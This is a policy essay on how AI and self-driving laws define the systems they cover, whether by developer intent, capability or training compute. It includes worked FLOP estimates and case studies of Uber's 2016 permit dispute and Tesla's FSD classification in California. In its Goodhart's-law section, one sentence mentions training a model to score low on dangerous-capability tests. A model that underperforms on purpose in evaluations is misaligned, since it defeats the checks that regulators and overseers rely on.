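# Defining regulated AI systems by developer intent, demonstrated capability or compute

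## Three ways to decide which AI systems a law covers

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely apply to every program that someone might call AI. A law's scope definition sets out which systems and models it applies to, and these are called covered systems. The law may require the developer of a covered system to test it, report on it or protect it from theft, or may prohibit building it at all. None of these rules apply to a system just outside the definition, even if it is very similar to a covered system.

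Legislatures have decided which AI systems a law covers in three main ways. Under an intent basis, coverage depends on what the developer meant, designed or declared the system to do. Under a capability basis, it depends on what the system can do, whether tests show it or experts expect it. Under an input basis, it depends on what went into making the system, such as money, chips or, most often, training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

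A mistake in the scope definition can undo a statute whose other provisions are sound. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and to build in a system that limited copies of copies. The Act applied only to devices "designed or marketed for the primary purpose of" copying digital music recordings and also "capable of" doing so, and its definition of those recordings excluded any object that held computer programs. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O’Scannlain (1999) held for a federal appeals court that the Rio, a portable MP3 player, was outside the Act because it copied songs only from computer hard drives, which hold programs. The computer was outside the Act too, because copying music was not its primary purpose. The royalty and copying rules therefore missed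 the devices that people went on to buy. The lower court had objected that this reading would let any recorder escape the Act by passing its music through a computer. O’Scannlain answered that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have designed the loophole. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, instead blames bad drafting, because Congress expected digital audio tape to become a household appliance and wrote its definitions around it.

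### Intent, capability and inputs in statutory language

The European Union's AI Act defines terms for both intent and capability. The European Commission's online text of the definitions, *Article 3*, gives a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". It gives "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the recorded abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most advanced ones) defines them partly by computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers such as 3.7 or 0.002, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The same definition combines compute with intent and capability. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025),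 it also requires that the model be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The bases differ in how early anyone can apply them. A regulator can assess intent before training starts, using the developer's plans and design documents, and again after release, using advertisements and instructions. Most of this evidence comes from the developer. The AI Act, for example, bases intended purpose on the provider's own instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. A regulator who doubts these documents needs internal records or has to watch how customers use the product.

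*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can generally measure what a model can do until it exists. A definition based on capability is therefore poorly suited to controlling training itself, though it can still work between training and release. Before training, a developer or regulator can only forecast capabilities, for example from the scores of smaller models. Between training and release, the developer usually holds the model and the test results, and outsiders depend on whatever access it grants. After release, anyone with access can run tests, and users may find abilities that the developer missed.

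An input basis provides a definite number earlier than the other two. A large training run needs chips and money that the developer must set aside in advance, so the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total before the main run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards. California's law also covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The developer again holds the best records, but if it rents chips from a cloud company, a regulator can check them against that company's records.

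### Gaming, obsolescence and the cost of a wrong line

Two tests apply to every definition in the cases that follow. The gaming test is whether a regulated party could escape the definition by changing a label, a design or a measurement while continuing the regulated activity. The obsolescence test is whether technical change would make a fixed definition serve its purpose less well, even if no one tried to evade it.

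The Soviet Union gamed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 within a few years. It and the United States had promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Soviet Union then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a circuit. Because an object that has not completed a circuit is not in orbit, the missiles complied with the treaty while allowing an attack from space that American early-warning radar would not detect. A 1979 agreement closed the gap by naming "fractional orbital missiles".

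That treaty was under-inclusive because it missed weapons that it was plainly meant to cover. An under-inclusive law leaves some harm unaddressed, and that harm grows once others learn where the gap is. An over-inclusive law covers things outside its purpose. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that the definition also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, already common in new models, because the feature briefly takes over the controls. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass a narrower one to avoid coming close to banning most new cars.

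Vague wording also causes problems even where a court might eventually interpret it correctly. Some companies comply with duties they don't have, others wrongly assume they are exempt, and both end up paying lawyers to find out whether the law covers them.

Whether a definition has become obsolete depends on what the legislature wanted it to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. That growth would make a 10^26 threshold far too broad if the legislature meant to single out the few models at the front of the field. But the law should cover the additional models if its purpose is to reach every model above a fixed level of danger and 10^26 marks that level.

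### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the thing a legislature wants to control. Proxies are often useful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's example of a 55 mph speed limit, which is a proxy for safe driving. The limit is imperfect because some people drive safely above it and some drive dangerously below it. But drivers and police can apply the number without argument, which they could not do with an instruction to "drive safely".

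A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law covers a model or presumes it covered. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but this link weakens as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of pictures fell from $1,000 to $5, through a combination of cheaper computing and better methods. A fixed threshold can therefore become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it while better methods let strong models stay below it.

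The link from capability to risk is also loose, because harm depends partly on where a system is and who uses it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) compares an industrial robot with a vending machine. Both can move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to injure someone.

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before a law attaches duties to a number of FLOP, developers choose their training compute for engineering reasons, so the figure gives some information about the resulting model. Once the law applies, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to stop just short of it, or to gain the missing ability in a way the count leaves out, such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Capability tests are open to the same pressure, since a developer can train a model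 to score low on a test of dangerous skills. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that compute is often considered a better proxy than the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the size of the training data, partly because compute is hard to manipulate.

### What legal scholars ask of a definition

Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, which in the EU follows from the principle that regulation must be proportionate. It should not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its aim. It should be precise and understandable, because people must be able to tell what the law requires of them; American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague. It should be practicable, so that someone can apply it with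 little effort and ordinary information, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. It is hard to make a definition both precise and flexible. A threshold such as 10^26 operations leaves little room for dispute when it becomes law but may be the wrong figure three years later. The phrase "the most advanced models" will still mean something then, but people will disagree about which models it covers.

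The term "artificial intelligence" meets these standards poorly, and Schuett concludes that legislatures should not use it to define a law's scope. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel 2025) supports this conclusion with a later survey of one hundred legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a basic calculator, and another third had no definition.

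Schuett would have legislatures start from the risk they want to reduce and describe its causes: how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Any one of these alone covers too much or too little, so Schuett would combine them. A rule might, for example, cover systems that recognise faces for the police (an application) and that learned from labelled examples (a technique). Each condition added with "and" narrows the law and gives developers another way to avoid it, as the makers of the Rio found, while each condition added with "or" widens it.

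Schuett rates capability definitions as precise and practicable, while *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that capabilities are far harder to measure accurately than compute. The disagreement comes mostly from their different examples. Schuett has in mind abilities that a machine either has or lacks, such as moving objects in a room. Skill at biology or hacking comes in degrees, so a legislature that regulates it has to choose a test and a passing mark.

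Some definitions use other elements besides these bases:

- **Risk itself.** Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, covered models that performed well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". A risk element can spare a capable model that is demonstrably harmless, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.
- **Novelty to the regulator.** American chemicals law requires a licence to make any "new chemical substance", and a substance is new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. An AI law on this pattern would cover unfamiliar models and release them as officials came to understand them. Someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar.
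- **Deployment context.** The AI Act counts a model's registered users among the factors that can bring it under stricter duties. The number of users bears on how far a harm could spread, though it reveals little about what the harm would be.

### One model under four definitions

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 300 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) and sells it as a coding assistant. Tests then show that it finds serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a computer system.

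The training compute follows from a rule of thumb that the European Commission accepts for some dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations such models need per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change takes about four. For the coding model this gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

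A regulator can check the figure with the other standard method described in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that rate, 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 105 days. If the developer's electricity bills and chip rentals indicate a run three times as long, something in the declared figures is wrong.

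Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI from making serious cyberattacks easier, and considers four ways to define the models its law will cover.

| Definition | Deciding fact | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: models meant for offensive cyber operations | The developer's documents describe a coding assistant | No |
| Capability: models able to find serious vulnerabilities | The test results | Yes |
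| Input: more than 10^25 FLOP, as in the AI Act | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Input: more than 10^26 FLOP, as in California | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

The two compute thresholds are far apart. The European Commission allows a 30% error in a developer's estimate, which here gives a range of about 3.2 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. To reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 56 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion.

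The capability answer is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on the exact wording of the definition. Executive Order 14110 referred to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the developer's lawyers could argue that the tests show only discovery. They could not argue that safeguards exempted the model, because a model met the order's definition even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous capability.

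The intent definition is the easiest of the four to game, because the developer can escape it just by writing a product description, which may even be sincere. To escape the capability definition, the developer has to make the model worse at finding flaws or make it look worse in the test, which is easier if the developer runs the test itself. To get under 10^25 FLOP without gaming the threshold, the developer would have to cut the training data to about 5.5 trillion tokens and accept a weaker model. Distillation is easier, because the European Commission does not require a developer to count the compute that trained the stronger parent model.

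The ranking changes as training methods improve. If better methods let a competitor build an equally capable model with a fifth of the computation, training it would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The capability definition would still cover the model, but only after the competitor had trained it and someone had run the test.

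## Uber's self-driving test in San Francisco, 2016

California's law on self-driving cars defines them by what they can do. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars it called self-driving, each with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Uber had no permit to test autonomous vehicles and said it did not need one, because its cars could not yet drive without a person watching them.

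### The statute and the testing permit

In 2012, California's legislature defined "autonomous technology" in section 38750 of the Vehicle Code as technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle" while no person is actively controlling or monitoring it. An autonomous vehicle is any vehicle with this technology built in. The statute excludes cars that have only driver aids, such as emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping (LegalFix, *Section 38750*, 2019). This exclusion kept the law from applying to ordinary cars with collision avoidance, which Nevada's 2011 law had covered by accident.

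The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added testing regulations in 2014, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints. Testing on public roads required a permit, which cost $150 for up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers. A company also had to train its test drivers and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Permit holders had to report collisions and disengagements, which are occasions when a driver took over from the technology for safety reasons.

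The regulations also required every test car to have a driver who was either controlling it or "actively monitoring" it, although the definition described cars that could drive without a monitor. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who followed the drafting in 2012, noticed the mismatch at the time. In the 2016 Associated Press report *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, Smith recalled discussing whether a company might one day skip the permit precisely because the law required human oversight during testing.

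### From the first emails to the revoked registrations

Uber and the DMV had been arguing for three months before the launch. Hawkins describes their September 2016 correspondence in *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show*. After a news site published video of an Uber test car on Market Street, Brian Soublet, a DMV lawyer, asked whether the car was in autonomous mode. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, answered that a person had been driving it to collect mapping data, and that Uber would not apply for a permit because its cars needed a human monitor at all times. Soublet replied that the car met the definition because of its installed equipment, and advised Uber to apply anyway "to eliminate any confusion". Levandowski called the equipment "cool safety technology" and wrote that a permit would reinforce "the misperception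 that we are an AV".

On 14 December Uber started matching some San Francisco riders with self-driving Volvo XC90s. In its launch announcement, Uber said the rules applied to cars able to drive without someone controlling or monitoring them, and that its own were "not yet ready" to do this. Soublet replied the same day in a letter reproduced in full in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016). He called the service illegal and threatened to seek an injunction, a court order to stop it. He also pointed out that twenty other companies had permits covering 130 test vehicles and more than 480 drivers.

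Uber refused again on 16 December, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). The state Attorney General's office intervened the same day. In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, Neri and Tigno (2016) told the company to remove the cars immediately or face a request for "injunctive and other appropriate relief".

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber vehicles. In a statement reprinted in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016), it said the registrations were "improperly issued" because the cars "were not properly marked as test vehicles". The DMV again invited Uber to apply for a permit, which it said it could issue less than 72 hours after receiving a completed application. Uber instead stopped the pilot and said it was looking for somewhere else to use the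 cars (Kokalitcheva, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*, 2016), and then sent them to Arizona.

The $150 permit fee can hardly have been the obstacle. The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months* (2017) reports that legal experts guessed Uber wanted to avoid the disengagement reports, which would have shown how often its drivers had to step in. That remains a guess, but it fits the rest of Uber's conduct better than the fee does. On 2 March 2017 Uber said it would seek the permit after all, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). By then, two of its cars were back on San Francisco's streets, driven manually. Uber later obtained the permit.

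The DMV ended the dispute by revoking the cars' registrations, and no court ruled on the definition. The DMV's reason was that the cars were not marked as test vehicles. Only autonomous vehicles need that marking, so the department was assuming the answer to the disputed question. A DMV spokeswoman told Hawkins that "we decide what's autonomous. And under our regulations, it was." The department could act on this view because it issues the registrations that cars need to use public roads. A regulator without that power would have had to defend its reading in court.

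### What "capability" meant to each side

Uber set out its legal case in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. The statement took capability to mean what a car can safely do today. It argued that because the statute refers to control "or monitoring", a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs someone to watch it is outside the definition. Levandowski said that Uber's cars also fell under the exclusion for driver aids, which applies to systems that cannot drive without a person's control or monitoring. He compared them with cars using Tesla's Autopilot, which handled much of the driving under the owner's supervision and needed no permit. He said Uber had asked the DMV what was technically different about its own system and had received no answer.

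The DMV's replies did not fully answer this argument. Its 2014 regulations covered a car "whether or not the technology is engaged", so a company could not avoid them by saying that a person was driving at the time. But that wording does not answer a company that says its technology lacks the capability altogether. Soublet's point about installed equipment has the same weakness, because equipment counts as autonomous technology only if it has the capability. In the December letter he relied instead on Uber's publicity, using evidence of intent to apply a definition based on capability. Uber had advertised "state-of-the-art self-driving technology" and said that it wanted to improve it "through real-world operations", from which Soublet concluded that Uber was "intending to test" autonomous technology.

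Smith (2016), in *Uber must follow California's laws*, sided with the DMV but took the law's wording more seriously, calling Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Companies test a self-driving system to develop the capability or to show that it is reliable. If a car's need for a monitor exempted it from the law, the testing rules would have covered no car on the road when the legislature passed them, and none in 2016 either, including the 130 vehicles that had permits.

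A defender of Uber could reply that the rules would still apply to finished systems that keep a driver only as a precaution during final trials. Such systems existed by early 2017. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) reported that manufacturers had developed vehicles capable of operating with nobody inside. But this reading would perversely exempt the least reliable prototypes from the testing rules' requirements for trained drivers, insurance and collision reports, and would cover a company only once its cars were good enough to drive alone.

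The definition does not include the word "safely", and one incident during the pilot shows why this matters. An Uber car ran a red light. The company blamed human error, but *The New York Times* later reported that the car had been driving itself and that Uber's cars had failed to recognise five other traffic lights. Such a car can drive without a person's control, even though it should not be allowed to. Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, used this distinction to fix the problem in the statute. Smith argued that a system under development may already be capable of driving unmonitored without having a demonstrated capability to do so safely, and compared such systems to children, some of whom can drive a car.

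Dropping "safely" creates a new problem because many driver-assistance systems on ordinary cars will also keep driving until something goes wrong, so they too might count as capable. To separate them, Smith distinguished a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith's 2016 comparison between Uber and Tesla had rested on similar facts. Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla's customers mostly wanted to get somewhere. An engineer could not establish these facts about what the companies were trying to do by measuring the cars' performance.

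Any capability definition has this problem when a law applies it during development. The developer is still building the ability it names, and the law exists partly to make that period safer. If the regulator waits for proof of the ability, the rules start too late, but if it accepts a partial or unreliable version, the rules also cover finished products that will never gain the full ability. To cover the prototype and exclude the similar product, the regulator has to consider what the developer intends the system to become.

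Better measurement would not have removed the need to ask that question, and the DMV found measurement difficult. It considered having independent testers assess how well vehicles performed driving tasks, but dropped the idea because it could not devise pass and fail criteria that every tester would use.

### How the DMV changed its definition

The DMV was already revising its regulations when Uber launched. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft dated 30 September 2016, kept the capability wording but added that an autonomous vehicle must meet Level 3, 4 or 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At those levels, the system is meant to do all the driving while engaged.

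The version that the department completed in February 2018 went further and deleted the capability phrase from the main definition, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "autonomous test vehicle" as one whose technology, "when engaged, performs the dynamic driving task" (steering, braking, watching the road and the other real-time work of driving) but which needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. Another paragraph says that the presence of the manufacturer's own monitor "shall not affect" whether a vehicle meets the definition. Uber had argued that its cars were outside the law because they needed supervision, but the 2018 wording made that need part of the definition of a test vehicle.

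The old problem remained in the detailed wording. A test vehicle still had to be "capable of operation" at Level 3 or above, and the exclusion still applied to systems not capable of sustained driving without a person's "constant control or active monitoring". One sentence therefore required the car to need continuous supervision, while the next two required it to be capable of driving without it. Apple raised the conflict in its comments on the draft. According to autoevolution's *Apple Asked the DMV in California to Change Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies*, the company pointed out that SAE's standard put a system with a supervising safety driver at Level 2, which is driver assistance. It asked the DMV to remove or clarify the paragraphs on levels and monitors, but the DMV kept both.

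Smith notes that later editions of SAE's standard call it incorrect to classify a feature as driver assistance merely because road testing requires supervision. The 2016 edition, which the 2018 regulations used, has no such sentence. The California DMV adopted the April 2021 edition in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), more than five years after Uber's launch. In a 2021 bill, the California Legislature added the SAE levels to the statute's definition of an autonomous vehicle but left the 2012 definition of autonomous technology unchanged.

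The DMV's next revision made intent an explicit part of the definition. California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025) proposed to cover vehicles that were either capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5 or designed with that goal. The rules adopted in 2026, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, describe an autonomous vehicle as "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at those levels. The department "may rely on any relevant information" to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and the media. Under this wording, Uber could not have avoided regulation by showing that its prototypes were unfinished, and its launch announcement would have counted against it.

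The gap is now much narrower, but the 2026 definition still begins with a vehicle "capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person, and only then mentions the design goal. The statute also still defines autonomous technology by capability, and a regulation cannot override a statute. A company could therefore repeat Uber's argument, but it would have to explain why the DMV had added a design goal and a sentence about monitors if neither made any difference. The new wording also gives more weight to what a manufacturer says it is building, and a manufacturer can say it is building only a driver aid.

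## Tesla's driver-assistance label and California's regulators, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 Tesla began giving a few customers a test version of software it called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Its City Streets feature could follow a route through town and respond to traffic lights and signs while the owner supervised from the driver's seat. *There Are No Truly Autonomous Driving Systems Available to Purchase Today* (Abuelsamid, 2021) pointed out that the release raised the question of how California's testing rules would apply. In 2016 Uber had argued that its cars lacked the capability named in the state's permit law, section 38750. Tesla had a further argument available because, since 2018, the DMV's definition had also referred to an engineering standard that classifies a driving feature by what its manufacturer intends it to do.

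### The SAE levels and design intent

That standard is SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021 edition). Its six levels differ in how they divide the driving between a person and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
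| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed, and the person watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person takes over when it asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving under set conditions and can reach a safe stop without help |
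| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, but anywhere a typical human driver could reasonably drive |

California's permit rules start at Level 3. Level 3 differs from Level 2 mainly in object and event detection and response, the engineering term for noticing what is on the road and reacting to it. At Level 3 the system performs this task, which the driver has to complete at Level 2. The person can then stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over.

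Under section 8.2 of the standard, levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured", because no complete set of tests could conclusively identify them. A feature's level reflects the role the manufacturer intends the system to have in the finished product, so an engineer cannot establish it just by watching the car drive. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature keeps its level on a road it cannot handle, as does a Level 4 feature in a prototype that still needs a test driver.

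This approach suits a document meant to help manufacturers explain a feature to its users. Drivers need to know whether they must watch the road, and the manufacturer knows what it designed the feature to do. SAE International warns that its levels impose no requirements and imply no judgment about safety. However, it lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among the standard's purposes, and California used the standard for that purpose.

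*Section 228.02* of the California Code of Regulations (2018), as it stood in 2024, classed a vehicle as autonomous only if it could perform the driving task without a person's control or monitoring and fit SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. By adopting the SAE levels, the DMV also adopted the rule that they reflect design intent. A manufacturer's statement that it meant a feature to stay at Level 2 therefore became evidence that the feature needed no permit, trained test drivers or reports to the state. Tesla reported zero miles of automated driving in the annual figures that California published in February 2021.

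### What Tesla told the DMV and the public

Tesla lawyer Eric Williams set out the company's position in a letter of 20 November 2020 to Miguel Acosta, then head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch. Abuelsamid quotes Williams as writing that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". Williams wrote that this was because the system could not recognise or respond to some events. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla listed road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads among these events.

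Acosta then asked about Tesla's plans for the feature. In a question that EV Pulse reproduces, the DMV requested documents on the "intended functionality for the final release" and asked which of the limitations would remain. This was the right question under section 8.2, because a limitation that the manufacturer intends to remove is weak evidence of the finished feature's level.

In a December letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Williams replied that Tesla did "not expect significant enhancements" in the system's ability to detect and respond to events. Tesla also expected no other change that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release would still be Level 2. Williams added, according to Carscoops, that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance package.

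Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was making different claims in public. In 2019 he had told investors to expect robotaxis "with no one in them" the following year. In a December 2020 interview, the same month as Williams's answer, he said he was "extremely confident" that Tesla's cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, according to Ars Technica.

The DMV asked Tesla about this difference in a call on 9 March 2021. Acosta's notes of the call are among the records that California DMV (2021) released to the transparency website PlainSite. When the DMV asked for an engineering view of Musk's messages about Level 5, Tesla's CJ Moore replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". Tesla's representatives said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement and could not say whether the software would reach Level 5 that year.

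Moore also said that to move to a higher level, the cars would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention. The pilot then had 824 cars, 753 with Tesla employees and 71 with other people, which had driven a little over 153,000 miles in total. Even if no driver had ever intervened, that was only about 15% of one million miles, far too little to show that the software had reached the lower figure.

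The same notes contain evidence that Tesla was using the pilot to develop the software. Tesla recorded when the feature failed or switched off. Moore called these events "disengagements", the term used in California's testing rules. Staff labelled video of them and used it to make improvements. Tesla planned to expand the pilot to about 1,600 cars. It would choose some of the new participants from referrals and check their driving through insurance data. It was also preparing a video to explain the feature to them.

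In a follow-up letter on 21 April, Acosta noted Tesla's Level 2 classification "notwithstanding other public messaging" and its commitment to seek permits before operating any Level 3 feature on public roads. Acosta also warned that public misunderstanding of the technology could have "tragic consequences", but did not say in the letter whether the DMV agreed with the classification.

### Level 2 on sale or Level 4 under test

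Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that Tesla had to choose between its two accounts. In *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* (2021), he reasoned from section 8.2 that a company is either deploying a Level 2 feature or testing a Level 4 one. If Tesla intended FSD to work eventually without a human driver, the feature was already Level 4 and the owner was acting as a test driver. If not, Tesla could call the feature Level 2, but advertising that suggested otherwise might get it into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Koopman cited the product's name, promotional videos and the talk of robotaxis as evidence of a Level 4 purpose.

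Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, then studied Tesla's correspondence and California's rules. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), they concluded that the feature was Level 3 or 4 and that Tesla was breaking California law by having customers test it on public roads. They urged Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify those customers as testers.

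The classification matters for safety because Level 4 tests and Level 2 products rely on different kinds of driver. Koopman explains that a Level 4 test needs a skilled safety driver who expects the system to make mistakes. A Level 2 product has to be acceptably safe with ordinary owners, who tend to become complacent when it works well. If Widen and Koopman were right, Tesla was running a Level 4 test with ordinary owners as the drivers.

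Tesla's main reply, already made in its letters, was that the car could not perform the whole driving task. A note on Level 2 in SAE International's standard gives this some support. It describes features as "not capable of recognizing or responding to" some events, which is very close to Williams's wording. But an unfinished Level 4 feature will also miss things, which is one reason it has a test driver, so the limitations fit both classifications. Moore's figure of one or two million miles has a similar problem, because it makes a car's level depend on performance, while under section 8.2 the manufacturer assigns the level.

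Tesla could make a better case from other parts of the standard. Section 8.2 refers to design intent "as defined by" the manufacturer, and Williams's December letter stated that intent directly. The levels also apply to individual features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking. Tesla could therefore say that City Streets was a finished Level 2 feature and that Musk's robotaxis would use a different one, in which case both the letters and Musk's predictions could be sincere.

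Tesla was improving FSD through software updates and feeding data from the pilot back into it, which weakens this defence. SAE's term "production design intent" is easy to apply to a car that finishes testing before it goes on sale, but much harder to apply to software that customers already have and that changes with each update. Musk also expected Tesla's cars to reach Level 5 within about a year, which left little time for a separate product.

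Widen and Koopman's argument also has weaknesses. It relies partly on "the reality of the FSD Beta Release's capabilities", but if limited performance cannot prove that a feature is Level 2, then impressive performance cannot prove Level 4 either. Their evidence about Tesla's purpose is stronger, but section 8.2 has no procedure for cases where a manufacturer tells a regulator one thing and its investors another. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by counting sales material as evidence of a system's intended purpose.

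California law created two more obstacles for them. In 2021 the state's rules still used the 2016 edition of J3016, which lacked the rule about supervised prototypes. This may not have mattered much. When the state amended the definition in 2022, it recorded the amendment as a "change without regulatory effect", which suggests that officials did not think the newer edition altered the law's coverage. The capability condition was a bigger obstacle. Even if City Streets was Level 4 by design, Tesla could argue, as Uber had, that a car needing constant supervision was not capable of driving without it. Smith rejected that argument for both companies, but no court had ruled on it.

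Koopman was right that the feature could not be both Level 2 and Level 4. Its level depended on what Tesla was trying to build, and Musk's statements give good reason to doubt the December letter. To settle this, the DMV would have needed Tesla's internal engineering plans or a rule about which of a company's statements to believe.

### How the DMV classified the feature

In early 2021 the DMV told Abuelsamid that it was still gathering information and had "not determined" whether cars with the update met its definition. By January 2022 it had concluded that FSD was a Level 2 system. TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* describes a letter in which Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, told a state senator of this conclusion and said the department had watched several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley.

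Gordon reported that in a November 2020 demonstration the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". This finding is about performance and depends on the word "safely", which is not in the statute's definition. In 2016 the DMV had decided that Uber's cars needed permits even though they were not yet ready to drive alone. Gordon also wrote that the department would require permits if "the capabilities of the feature" came to meet the definition. Under that approach, a company could develop a self-driving system with its customers for years and need a permit only when the system was nearly finished.

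The two cases differed. Uber had announced a self-driving pilot and put its own trained operators in the cars, so it resembled the companies that held testing permits. Tesla was distributing a feature to car owners and had told the DMV in writing that the feature would stay at Level 2. Requiring Tesla to get a permit would also have meant treating hundreds of drivers, and soon many more, as test drivers. These differences may explain the DMV's caution, but they do not show that a feature's level depends on a demonstration.

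### The DMV's case against Tesla's advertising

The DMV took action against Tesla's marketing instead. It licenses car manufacturers and dealers as well as autonomous vehicle tests, and in November 2023 it filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences for misleading advertising. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website from May 2021 and had described a system "designed to be able to" make short and long trips while the person in the driver's seat did nothing.

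An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December. It held that both names were misleading and broke state law, because cars with these features had not been able to drive autonomously when the advertisements ran and still could not.

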